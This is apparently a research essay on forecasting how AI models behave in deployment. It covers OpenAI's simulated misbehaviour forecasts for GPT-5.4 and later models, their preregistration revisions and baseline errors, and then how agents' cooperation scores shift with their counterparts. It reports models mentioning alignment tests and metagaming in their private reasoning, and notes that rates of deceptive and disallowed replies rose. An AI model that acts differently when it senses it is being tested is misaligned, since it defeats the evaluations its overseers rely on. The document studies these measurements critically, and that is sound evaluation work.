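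However, a model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it. A model that correctly identifies a competition problem, for example, has little reason to answer it differently. The classifying copy also had a finished conversation to read and a direct question to answer, while the model that wrote the replies had neither. The monitors of private reasoning give more relevant evidence, and on those measures the tests for scheming still differ from real use by a factor of about 1,500 for mentions of an alignment test and about 500 for metagaming.

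The low figures for the simulation also come from an easy case, in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment. A new model has to continue conversations written partly by its predecessor and might detect the change in style. A simulation can also look realistic without being accurate. This one was nearly indistinguishable from real use on the first measure, but the same general method underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold.

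A reader of the forum post asked what kinds of situations lead a model to mention being tested during a simulation, and whether these are the situations that matter most for safety. One reply gave the example of tools that return errors, or a file that someone has edited since the model last looked at it. It said that such surprises occur in both real and simulated use, and that they may be why awareness is lower in simulations without imitated tools. If so, lower awareness may mean that the simulation leaves out these surprises rather than that it is better, and Williams and colleagues point out that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior.

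### Graders, rare events and missing users

The same graders produced the labels for both the forecasts and the outcomes. This makes the comparison fair, but a grader's mistakes can go unnoticed. A grader that regularly mislabels jokes as harassment will do so both before and after release, so the forecast may match the outcome even though both are wrong.

False alarms are a particular problem for rare behaviors. If a model never does something but the grader wrongly flags one reply in 20,000, the recorded rate will be 5 per 100,000, which is higher than the observed rate for extremism. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier safety reports, but its graders can still make mistakes. In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a poor score on the challenging prompts about hate to requests for translations, which don't violate its policies. Grading some of the deception categories also depends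 on the model's private reasoning, so it would become harder if future models reasoned less openly.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Forecasts slightly above this limit are also very uncertain. For example, the forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism corresponds to only two or three cases in a sample of 200,000 replies. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million, and Williams and colleagues recommend continuing to search for such failures with adversarial tests.

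The sample includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use them to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and OpenAI's own staff. It also excludes the API, through which other companies build GPT-5.4 into their products. A purchasing agent would most likely run through the API, so the main results don't directly cover one.

Outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private, although a version that uses public chat data gave weaker but still informative forecasts. They also can't verify OpenAI's statement that nobody on the research team looked at the outcomes early. The company has an interest in showing that it can predict how its models will behave, but the paper reports results unfavorable to the method, including its failure to beat the previous rates.

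In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI describes the forecasts as mainly a check for serious deterioration, which would have led it to investigate further. The results support this modest use better than they support relying on exact rates. OpenAI also notes that the forecasts cover only the model itself, and that other safeguards in ChatGPT may stop a harmful reply before the user sees it. OpenAI made similar estimates for GPT-5.5, and its report on GPT-5.6 includes a section on forecasting changes in disallowed content.

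The simulation stops after one reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. This is plausible for a chatbot, because a grader can often recognize harassment or a false claim in a single message. Cooperation is harder to judge from one reply. A replayed conversation could show whether a purchasing agent breaks an agreement at its next move, but not how the seller would respond or whether the agent would then return to the agreement.

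## What changed between registration and publication in the GPT-5.4 study

The results in the previous section are the last of three versions. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts, replaced them with new ones after GPT-5.4's release, and corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes. They summarize all three versions in an appendix, so readers can see how the conclusions changed.

The researchers filed their first registration on March 6, 2026, with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. They planned to score the forecasts on conversations from March 12 to 26. On April 20, 25 days after that window closed, they filed an amended registration with new forecasts because they had made the simulation more realistic. They say the amendment left the categories, window, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests unchanged, and that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.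 They then found the two errors, both in the baseline figures.

The table gives the average difference in loss between the simulation and each baseline, in units of 10⁻⁵. Negative differences favor the simulation.

| Stage | Difference from previous rates | p | Difference from Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6: original forecasts | +4.8 | 0.64 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| April 20: new forecasts | −7.8 | 0.20 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
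| Final: April forecasts, corrected baselines | +3.2 | 0.66 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

The simulation never clearly beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, but it looked much better in the April version than in the final one. In April, it did better than the previous rates on average and in 12 of 20 categories, and it had a highly significant advantage over OpenAI's usual tests.

The evidence that simulation predicts outcomes better than the usual tests, the Challenging Prompts, has a different weakness at each stage. The March forecasts were recorded before any of the measured conversations took place, but their advantage was not significant. The April forecasts were significantly better than the baseline, but the baseline had been miscalculated. The final version corrects the baseline and still supports the claim, but the researchers had seen the outcomes when they made the correction.

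For this reason, Williams and colleagues say nobody should call the final result confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05. Analysts who can see the outcomes may search harder for errors that hurt their method than for errors that help it, or stop searching once they like the result. That seems unlikely here, because both corrections made the method look worse. The result is still fragile, since p would have been above 0.05 if two more of the 512 sign combinations had favored the simulation as strongly as the observed data did. The researchers had also registered this comparison as secondary to the one with the previous rates.

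The change in the p-value from 0.13 to 0.047 is not very meaningful, though, because the simulation's average advantage was almost the same in March as in the final version. The p-value also depends on how evenly the nine categories contribute to that average, and with so few categories, a change in one or two can shift it a lot.

### One wrong number

Both corrections were to the baselines, so the forecasts did not change after April 20. The registration listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 cases per 100,000 replies, but this was a copying error and the correct rate was 267.7. The simulation forecast a rate of 127.2 for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 322.3. The forecast was therefore more accurate than the mistaken baseline but much less accurate than the correct one.

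The scoring rule from the previous section shows how much this mattered. With an observed rate q of 0.003223, the correction lowers the baseline's loss by:

q ln(267.7/74) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − 0.002677)/(1 − 0.00074)]

= 0.00414 − 0.00193

= 0.00221

That is 11.1 × 10⁻⁵ when averaged over 20 categories, which accounts for the entire shift from −7.8 to +3.2. A single copying error had made the simulation look better on average than a forecast of no change.

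Williams and colleagues don't say whether the March registration contained the same error. If it did, the March forecasts were worse than the table suggests, and the average difference with the correct rate would have been about +16. The appendix doesn't score the March forecasts against corrected baselines. That would be the most informative row, because it would compare forecasts made before the outcomes existed with the right baselines. It should be possible to calculate, since the registration is public and the paper gives the observed rates.

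The other error was in the software that turned scores on the Challenging Prompts into forecasts. Correcting it made that baseline stronger. The simulation's average advantage shrank by a third, and it was ahead in six of the nine categories instead of eight.

### The forecasts OpenAI had on release day

GPT-5.4 Thinking was probably released on March 5, although Williams and colleagues describe March 6 as before the release. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives March 5 as the release date, and OpenAI's system card has the same date. The paper's window also implies a March 5 release, because days 7 to 21 correspond to March 12 to 26. A gradual rollout or a time zone difference might explain the discrepancy.

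The scoring isn't affected, because the measured conversations began six days after the registration. But the registration, filed on March 6, can't show what OpenAI expected when it decided to release the model. The system card can, because it includes OpenAI's estimates for the 11 kinds of disallowed content and for several deceptive behaviors. The disallowed-content estimates are given as the share of acceptable replies, which for harassment was 99.9534%, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies.

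The table sets the card's estimates beside the April forecasts and the rates that Williams and colleagues later observed, all per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 (system card) | GPT-5.4 forecast (system card) | GPT-5.4 forecast (April 20) | GPT-5.4 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 55.9 | 46.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 59.5 | 47.1 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
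| Emotional reliance | 16.2 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 27.1 | 20.1 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Mental health | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.6 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 19.8 | 22.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.6 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Violence | 10.8 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

This comparison is only a rough check. The paper gives GPT-5.2 a rate of 88.7 for sexual content, while the card gives 59.5, so the two must differ in their graders or samples. The card's estimates may also differ from those the researchers registered a day later.

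Even so, ten of the 11 release-day estimates were too low. They predicted the direction of change correctly in only four categories, whether one uses GPT-5.2's rates from the card or the paper. In total, they implied 17% fewer violations than the card recorded for GPT-5.2, but the observed total for GPT-5.4 was 29% higher than the paper's total for GPT-5.2.

The April forecasts got seven of the 11 directions right, measured against the paper's rates for GPT-5.2, though two of those were close to no change. The new simulation was probably better, as the researchers had intended, but it came too late for the release decision. OpenAI wrote in the card that its estimates were an additional sign that very significant increases were unlikely. By the paper's measurements, the rate of replies encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance then rose from 12.6 to 32.1, and hate more than doubled. A company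 using these estimates as a warning system would have had no warning of either increase. Both kinds of reply remained rare, at less than one reply in 2,500, so OpenAI might have released the model anyway.

### What the record could and could not settle

Without the registration and the appendix, outsiders would have seen only the final figures. They would not have known that the simulation's lead over the previous rates appeared in April and disappeared with one correction, or that its advantage over the usual tests was not significant in March. Williams and colleagues also disclosed errors that had favored their own method and that few readers could have found.

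In its summary for a wider audience, OpenAI writes that the predictions for GPT-5.4 were preregistered, but it doesn't mention the new forecasts or the corrections. The claim of preregistration is true, because the April forecasts were on record before the team looked at the outcomes. But most readers would take it to mean that the forecasts were fixed before the release.

The registry's time stamp proves that the researchers filed new forecasts on April 20, but it can't rule out that they had seen some outcomes by April 19. GPT-5.4 had been in use for more than six weeks, the conversations were on OpenAI's own systems, and the forecasters were OpenAI employees.

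OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated April 23, includes rates of misbehavior in real GPT-5.4 conversations. Someone at OpenAI had therefore graded such conversations no later than two days after the forecasting team's first look. This is not evidence that the team looked early, since two days may have been enough for the work, or other employees may have done it. But outsiders must rely on OpenAI's statement that it kept forecasting and grading separate.

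Outside forecasters would remove part of this problem. To test a method outsiders could use, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for deceptive behaviors rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference may be due to chance.

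An outsider could register WildChat forecasts as soon as a model became available, and nobody would need to trust that they hadn't seen the company's records, but the company would still have to measure and publish the outcomes. Under a stricter arrangement, an independent body would hold the real conversations, or at least the grades, until the forecasters had filed their final version.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

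OpenAI has kept publishing simulated rates before its releases. For GPT-5.5, it estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would count as harassment. It called the method experimental and warned that some estimates were significantly biased. It expected some deceptive behaviors to become more common and others less common. The simulation showed more fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected false alarms caused by the software that removes personal details from conversations.

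Nobody outside OpenAI knows how accurate these forecasts were. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) that it had changed its simulation so much that the real rates for GPT-5.5 were no longer comparable with the April estimates. It therefore considered a fair validation infeasible and said it would prioritize validation in future cards.

A company should still be able to score an old forecast after changing its simulation, because the forecast is already published. But it has to measure outcomes the same way, with the same graders and the same rules for selecting conversations. Those seem to have changed as well. In July, OpenAI forecast 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, less than a sixth of the April figure for GPT-5.5. Yet when it simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most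 of the drop must therefore come from the change in measurement.

OpenAI could have avoided this by keeping a copy of the old graders and running them on a sample of GPT-5.5 conversations. Williams and colleagues describe this step as an integral part of their method. If a company replaces its measuring procedure between every forecast and its outcome, its forecasts can't be shown to be wrong.

The forecasts for Sol are better designed in one respect, because OpenAI compared a simulation of Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so errors common to both largely cancel out. OpenAI expected about as much disallowed content as before, with two exceptions. It expected sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and unsafe replies about mental health to fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of categories.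 With ten categories and no real changes, this would produce about one false alarm on average, so one of the two exceptions could easily be noise.

The July card also gives a median error of a factor of 1.2. OpenAI obtained it by simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, so it measures only the error from the simulated environment rather than a forecast's total error. The figure is encouraging because the environment caused the worst errors in the GPT-5.4 study, but an actual forecast would normally have a somewhat larger error.

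OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the longer system card, reports a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior. The overview doesn't predict a rate for Astra in actual use or set a date for checking one. It also doesn't score the July forecasts about Sol.

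OpenAI has published no scored follow-up on disallowed content in its cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, or in its overview for Astra. It probably has the data to do one for Astra. OpenAI says it monitors all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers to detect misaligned behavior, and that it has a similar system for its own staff. If it used the same definition of a serious flag for Astra and Sol, it could check whether Astra really receives half as many as Sol on comparable tasks.

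## Why validity can decline when the other agents change

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were wrong partly because users' messages changed between the simulation and the release. The mix of sellers that a purchasing agent meets, its counterpart population, can also change after the agent is tested. The agent may then cooperate more or less than its test score implied, even though the agent itself has not changed.

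### Fixed weights in the test, changing weights in use

Suppose we sort an agent's counterparts into types, such as reciprocators, which return cooperation, and defectors, which never cooperate. The agent's overall cooperation rate is then a weighted average of its rates with each type:

C_i(t) = Σ_j p_j(t) c_ij

Here C_i(t) is the cooperation rate of model i at time t, p_j(t) is the share of its interactions that are with agents of type j, and c_ij is how often it cooperates with them. A test score is also a weighted average, but the researchers who build the test choose its weights and keep them fixed, while the weights in deployment keep changing.

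Two invented models show what this can do to a ranking.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with reciprocators | 90% | 70% |
| Cooperation with defectors | 10% | 60% |
| Overall, with 80% reciprocators | 74% | 68% |
| Overall, with 50% reciprocators | 50% | 65% |

Model A's first overall figure is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A company that tested both models with 80% reciprocators would conclude that A is more cooperative. If only half of the actual sellers are reciprocators, B's overall figure is 15 points higher than A's, although neither model has changed. The two figures are equal when about 71% of interactions are with reciprocators.

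With two types, the change in a model's overall rate equals the change in the share of reciprocators times the gap between its two rates. A's gap is 80 points, so a 30-point fall in that share lowers its overall rate by 24 points. B's gap is 10 points, so its rate falls by only 3. This decay is worse than most of the calibration drift in hospitals, which left the ranking of patients largely intact. Here, adding the same correction to both forecasts would still leave A ahead of B.

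Rankings of real models could reverse in the same way. To check, we can take the models' cooperation rates in Affonso after a partner cooperates and after it defects, and weight them by how often different partners cooperate.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | 70% cooperative moves | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 66% | 49% | 31% | 13% |
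| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 59% | 42% | 25% | 9% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 53% | 43% | 33% | 23% |
| Ministral 14B | 48.3% | 24.1% | 41% | 36% | 31% | 27% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is the most cooperative of the five models among friendly partners, but Ministral 14B is the most cooperative among hostile ones. Some rankings don't depend on the partners. For example, Opus cooperates more than Gemini 3 Flash after either move, so it ranks higher with any mix of partners. The values in the four right-hand columns were calculated rather than observed, and they ignore the round number and the type of game. Opus also faced only fixed strategies, unlike the other four models.

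Nobody chose the mix of opponents in such tests to match the mix in a market. Affonso used 13 fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Four of them mostly copy the partner's last move and one always defects, so a model that plays each strategy once faces four copiers and one constant defector. Other researchers might reasonably pick a different list and get a different ranking.

### When known types become more or less common

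The problem is easiest to fix when the types of agents stay the same and only their shares change. Researchers can then multiply the rate they measured for each type by that type's new share and add up the results, which is called reweighting. This gives the right answer for A and B in the new market without new tests.

A simulation in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the models' shares of a population alone can affect the average payoff. The researchers recorded the payoffs of six language models playing four social dilemmas with one another. They then simulated a population that began with equal shares of all six, and let the models that earned more become more common over 1,000 steps. On a scale from 0% for universal defection to 100% for universal cooperation, the average payoff rose from 59% to 99% in the repeated games and fell from 7% to 2% in games played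 only once. The models made no new decisions during these steps, so the changes came entirely from their shares of the population.

A model's rank can also change. In one of the public goods games, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the mixed population and the second-lowest at the end. Tewolde and colleagues point out that researchers can only measure an agent's performance in such games relative to a population. Their own average score assumes that all six models are equally common.

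Reweighting makes several assumptions:

- Researchers know the current shares. They have to record the agent's deals and recognize the type of seller in each one. They should count deals rather than sellers, because one supplier may account for half of all purchases.
- The members of a type are similar. If some "reciprocators" forgive a late payment and others retaliate for months, a shift from the forgiving to the unforgiving changes c_ij while p_j stays the same.
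- The rates from the test also hold on the job. Reweighting corrects the mix of partners, but it can't make a game more like purchasing.

The test must also have included enough decisions with each type of partner. Suppose model B's score comes from 100 independent decisions, 80 with reciprocators and 20 with defectors, and has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If defectors later account for 90% of deals, the reweighted forecast depends almost entirely on those 20 decisions, and its standard error rises to about 10 points. Researchers should include many decisions with partner types that are rare today but could become common.

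### When new types appear

Reweighting fails when the agent meets a type of counterpart that the test did not include, because nobody has measured c_ij for it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that three models that always cooperated with copies of themselves stopped doing so when paired with a smaller model that defected. A test that used only copies would have recorded 100% cooperation for all three.

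Researchers can still calculate how much damage a new type could do. If it accounts for a share s of interactions and the old types keep their relative shares, the new overall rate must lie between two limits:

(1 − s) C_i ≤ new rate ≤ (1 − s) C_i + s

The lower limit assumes that the model never cooperates with the new type, and the upper limit assumes that it always does. If 20% of sellers are new, A's cooperation rate could be anywhere from 59% to 79% instead of 74%, and B's could be anywhere from 54% to 74% instead of 68%. These ranges overlap, so the forecast no longer shows which model is more cooperative. A is certain to stay ahead only if the new type accounts for less than about 6% of interactions.

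To narrow these limits, researchers have to get a copy of the new agent and test their model against it. Until then, they can assume that the model will respond to the new type as it does to the most similar old one. This may be a sensible guess, but the earlier test provides no evidence for it.

### When counterparts adapt to the model

The hardest case is when sellers change their behavior because of the model they are dealing with. Publishing a test result could cause this.

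Suppose an evaluator publishes how often models A and B cooperate with each type of seller, and the payoffs are those of the cap-swapping game. A seller's average payoff is then 1, plus twice the model's cooperation rate, minus the seller's own. A reciprocator ends up cooperating about as often as the model does.

| Seller's strategy | Average payoff against A | Average payoff against B |
|---|---|---|
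| Reciprocate | 1 + 1.8 − 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 1.4 − 0.7 = 1.7 |
| Always defect | 1 + 0.2 − 0 = 1.2 | 1 + 1.2 − 0 = 2.2 |

Sellers who read the results and want to earn as much as possible will reciprocate with A and defect against B. A will then cooperate 90% of the time and B 60%. If 80% of sellers were reciprocators beforehand, the forecasts of 74% for A and 68% for B were correct when the evaluator published them but became wrong because sellers read them.

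If researchers classify sellers by the software they run, c_ij itself changes when one supplier's software switches from reciprocating to defecting against B. B's cooperation rate with that software drops from 70% to 60%. Researchers could instead describe the switch as a change in the shares of reciprocators and defectors, but they would then need different shares for each model and would only learn them after sellers had adapted.

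There is some evidence that software agents react to a partner's record. In one set of games, Tewolde and colleagues gave agents a new partner each round and showed them the partner's recent moves. The agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. Sellers' software might respond differently to a published score than to a list of moves.

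### Performative prediction

Forecasts that influence their own outcomes are called performative. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a mathematical theory of them. The central quantity is the performative risk, the average error of a forecasting rule θ on the outcomes that occur when people act on it:

performative risk(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

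Here ℓ is the error on one case z, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from using the rule. In ordinary forecasting, D does not depend on θ. A rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the outcomes it produces, so refitting it to those outcomes would not change it. It is performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower performative risk.

The natural way to look for a stable rule is to refit repeatedly. Suppose other agents exploit a model more when its published cooperation score is higher, so that the model's actual cooperation rate is 90% minus half its score. An evaluator who publishes 70% will observe a rate of 55%. If the evaluator then publishes 55%, the rate will be 62.5%, and further rounds will approach 60%, where the published score equals the actual rate.

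Refitting can also increase the error. If the actual rate is 132% minus 1.2 times the score, a published score of 60% still matches the actual rate. But if the evaluator starts at 70% and publishes each new result as the next score, the scores go to 48%, then 74%, then 43%, with larger errors each time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a regularized method that slows the retraining and prevents large jumps. In this example, an evaluator who moved the score only halfway towards each new result would publish 70%, 59% and 60.1%, soon settling at 60%. This works only if sellers respond to scores in the same way each time.

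Even a stable forecast may be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which repeated refitting converges on the rule with the highest performative risk. A forecast can also be accurate only because people believed it. Suppose model A cooperates 90% of the time with sellers who reciprocate and 10% of the time with sellers who defect. Sellers see only each model's overall test score, and they reciprocate if it is at least 55% and defect otherwise. If the test used 80% reciprocators, A scores 74%, so sellers reciprocate and A cooperates 90% of the time. If the test used 50% reciprocators, A scores 50%, so sellers defect and A cooperates 10% of the time. The researchers' choice of test partners would have determined how A behaved, and later scores based on its conduct in use would confirm either result.

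*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies this problem in general. It shows how to construct predictors whose predictions influence the data yet remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and it examines whether such predictors are valuable. A good match between a cooperation measure's forecast and the outcome is therefore weaker evidence of its validity if sellers knew the forecast.

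The guarantees for repeated refitting also depend on assumptions about behavior. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), performative prediction theory assumes that behavior responds smoothly, while related theories model what the people affected want. Sellers with a 55% cut-off do not respond smoothly, because a tiny change in a score near the cut-off can reverse how they treat the model.

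### The Lucas critique

Economists met the same problem earlier, when governments began to use statistical models to choose policies. Those models had roughly this form:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

The state of the economy depends on its previous state, on policy, on random shocks, and on parameters that describe how people and companies behave. Economists estimated these parameters from past data and then kept them fixed when simulating new policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that the parameters reflect decisions people made when they expected the old policy. If the policy changes, their decisions change, and so do the parameters.

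His best-known example concerns inflation. When producers see their own prices rise, they can't immediately tell whether all prices are rising or only theirs, so they produce more. In simplified form:

output = normal output + k × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal, and economists will see a reliable trade-off in the data. But if the government raises inflation to 4% permanently, producers come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation becomes zero, and the extra output disappears.

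The rates c_ij could mislead a company in the same way. Suppose it lets model A handle 1% of its purchases, and the results match the forecast. Sellers have little reason to adjust their software for so few deals. If the company then lets A handle all its purchases, sellers have a strong reason to study how A responds to a broken promise. The successful trial is weak evidence of what they will do then, even if nobody publishes a score.

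Lucas accepted that the economic models forecast well over the next few quarters. Forecasters regularly adjusted them to fit recent errors, which he considered sensible. But he argued that short-term accuracy gave no evidence about the effects of a new policy. Similarly, a company that recalibrates its cooperation forecast every month may track its agent closely and still be unable to predict what will happen when it doubles the agent's budget or publishes its test results.

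Lucas also argued that people's responses are easier to predict if a policy follows a rule they know and understand. An evaluator could apply this by publishing scores on a fixed schedule and explaining how it calculates them. After several rounds, researchers might be able to estimate how sellers react to a higher or lower score, which they couldn't do if publication were irregular.

Economists disagree about how much this critique matters in practice. Marcellino and Salmon write that some accept it almost without question while many others ignore it. For AI agents, its importance depends partly on whether counterparts know which model they are facing. If a purchasing agent doesn't identify its model and deals with each seller only once, sellers have little to adapt to.

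### Separating a changed model from a changed population

If an agent starts breaking more agreements, its owner needs to know whether the agent or its counterparts have changed. One way to find out is to test the agent against a reference panel of counterparts and keep everything about the panel fixed, including the software, instructions, payoffs and number of rounds. If a new version of the model scores differently against this panel by more than chance would explain, the model has changed. If the panel score is steady but the agent's behavior in use has changed, the likely cause is a change in the counterparts it meets there or in some other feature of the job.

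Affonso's fixed strategies can serve as such a panel. One of their stated purposes was to keep partners from adapting, and they are easy to preserve because they are short scripts. A panel of language models would be more realistic, but developers can alter or withdraw models they host, so researchers would need models they can download.

A frozen panel keeps the partners' rules constant, but their moves still depend on the model being tested, because many of the strategies punish defection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was responding to cooperation 73% of the time, compared with only 53% for GPT-5.3. Researchers should therefore record how a model responds to each move as well as its average response.

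Sometimes the model and the population change together. Suppose an update lowers model A's cooperation rate with reciprocators from 90% to 80% and raises its rate with other agents from 10% to 30%, while the share of reciprocators falls from 80% to 50%. Overall cooperation falls from 74% to 55%, and researchers can divide this 19-point drop between the two changes in two ways.

| | Due to the update | Due to the new mix |
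|---|---|---|
| Update first, then new mix | −4 points | −15 points |
| New mix first, then update | +5 points | −24 points |

Both calculations are correct. The update made the model less cooperative with reciprocators and more cooperative with defectors, so whether it became more cooperative overall depends on how much weight each group gets. Researchers who report only one of these figures should say which mix of reciprocators and defectors they used.

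If the panel score hasn't changed, researchers can look for the cause in the population. They first reweight the old rates for each type of seller by that type's current share. If the result matches the agent's recent conduct, a shift in the mix of known types is probably enough to explain the change. If not, they can check whether the discrepancy comes from sellers that fit no known type. If it comes from sellers of known types instead, those sellers may have adapted.

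Adaptation is hard to prove because sellers may have changed their software for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of goods. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats detecting drift caused by predictions as a separate problem. A company could test for adaptation by revealing the model's score to a random half of sellers. If the two groups then treat the agent differently, the published score is affecting them. This assumes that sellers who see the score don't share it with the others.

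### Models that treat every partner alike

A natural objection is that a model with a genuinely cooperative disposition would cooperate with everyone, and its score would then be immune to all of this. The mathematics supports the objection. If c_ij has the same value c_i for every type, the shares have no effect:

C_i(t) = Σ_j p_j(t) c_i = c_i

For a measured cooperation rate to stay valid when new types of partners appear or partners adapt, the model must also cooperate at the same rate with partners nobody has tested and with partners that are trying to exploit it.

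The models that come close to treating every partner alike rarely cooperate. In Affonso's data, four of the 25 models had gaps of less than 10 points between their responses to cooperation and defection. All four cooperated in less than 20% of rounds overall, and a rate near zero leaves little room for a gap. The eight models that cooperated in more than half of rounds all had gaps of at least 48 points. The cooperation scores of the models that look most cooperative are therefore the most sensitive to the mix of partners.

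A cooperative model may follow a stable rule, such as copying its partner's last move, even if its cooperation rate isn't stable. Researchers should then measure how the model responds to each type of partner and weight those responses by the current mix of types, instead of treating its average cooperation rate as a trait. This would protect the forecast from changes in the mix of known types, though a seller who understood the rule could still exploit it.

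To show that a model's cooperation rate is stable, researchers would have to find nearly the same rate across very different types of partner. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates with each type, so if those rates all lie within 5 percentage points of one another, changing the mix of those types can't move the overall rate by more than 5 points. For a model that cooperates about half the time, researchers would need around 770 independent decisions with each of two types to rule out a difference of more than 5 points, even if the true difference were zero. They should also test partners they didn't use when choosing the measure, and search for partner strategies that make the model stop cooperating.

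## Experiments with unfamiliar and changing partners

Researchers can measure how much an agent's results depend on its partners by keeping the agent fixed and changing who it plays with. They first did this with short computer programs, then with agents trained by trial and error, and more recently with language models. Most of these experiments record how many points an agent earns rather than how often it cooperates. An agent can earn many points by exploiting generous partners, so a high score doesn't prove that it cooperates.

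### Axelrod's two tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and published the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Fourteen programs, plus one that moved at random, played matches of 200 rounds. Tit for tat, one of the simplest entries, won by cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move. For a second tournament, Axelrod sent entrants his analysis of the first. They submitted 62 programs, and tit for tat won again.

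Axelrod found that tit for two tats, a program that retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it finished 24th.

One of the problems for tit for two tats was an entry called Tester, which defects in the first round to find out whether its partner retaliates. If the partner does, Tester cooperates and then plays tit for tat. Otherwise, it soon starts defecting in every other round. Tester never defects twice in a row against tit for two tats, so tit for two tats never retaliates. Axelrod's payoffs were 5 for a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. Once Tester starts defecting in every other round, it alternates between 5 and 3 points and averages 4, while tit for two tats alternates between 0 and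 3 and averages 1.5.

Tit for two tats used the same rule that would have won the first tournament, and the payoffs were unchanged. Axelrod had made the match length uncertain, but the main difference was the set of opponents, which included programs by people who had read about the first tournament.

Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common. A program called Harrington had finished eighth in the second tournament, mostly by exploiting weak opponents. It spread at first, but as the weak programs died out, it eventually died out too, even though its rule had not changed.

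Later tournaments had other winners. Stewart and Plotkin (2012), in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran one with 19 strategies, some of them a newly discovered kind that can enforce a fixed relation between the two players' scores. A generous strategy of this kind came first, ahead of tit for tat. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, analyzed 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments. No strategy did well in every type of tournament tested. The most successful ones tended to cooperate about as often as the average strategy in their tournament, or at a rate that depended on that average.

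### Training with one population, testing with another

Axelrod's programs followed rules written by people. Agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) develop their behavior while playing with particular partners, and that behavior may not work well with others. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a set of tests for this problem in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*.

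Melting Pot has 21 small simulated worlds, called substrates. In one, players pick apples, which stop growing back in a patch once someone takes the last one. The researchers train a group of agents together in a substrate and then test them there, without further learning, alongside "background" players they did not encounter in training. There are more than 80 of these test scenarios, each combining a substrate with a background population. Because the agents have already trained in the substrate, a poor result is probably due to the unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) follows the same principle.

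Some scenarios put the tested agents in the majority and others in the minority. Leibo and colleagues explain why both matter with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small share of traffic or most of it, and the share may change from day to day.

The main result is the average reward of the tested agents, without the background players. To compare scenarios, the researchers rescale it:

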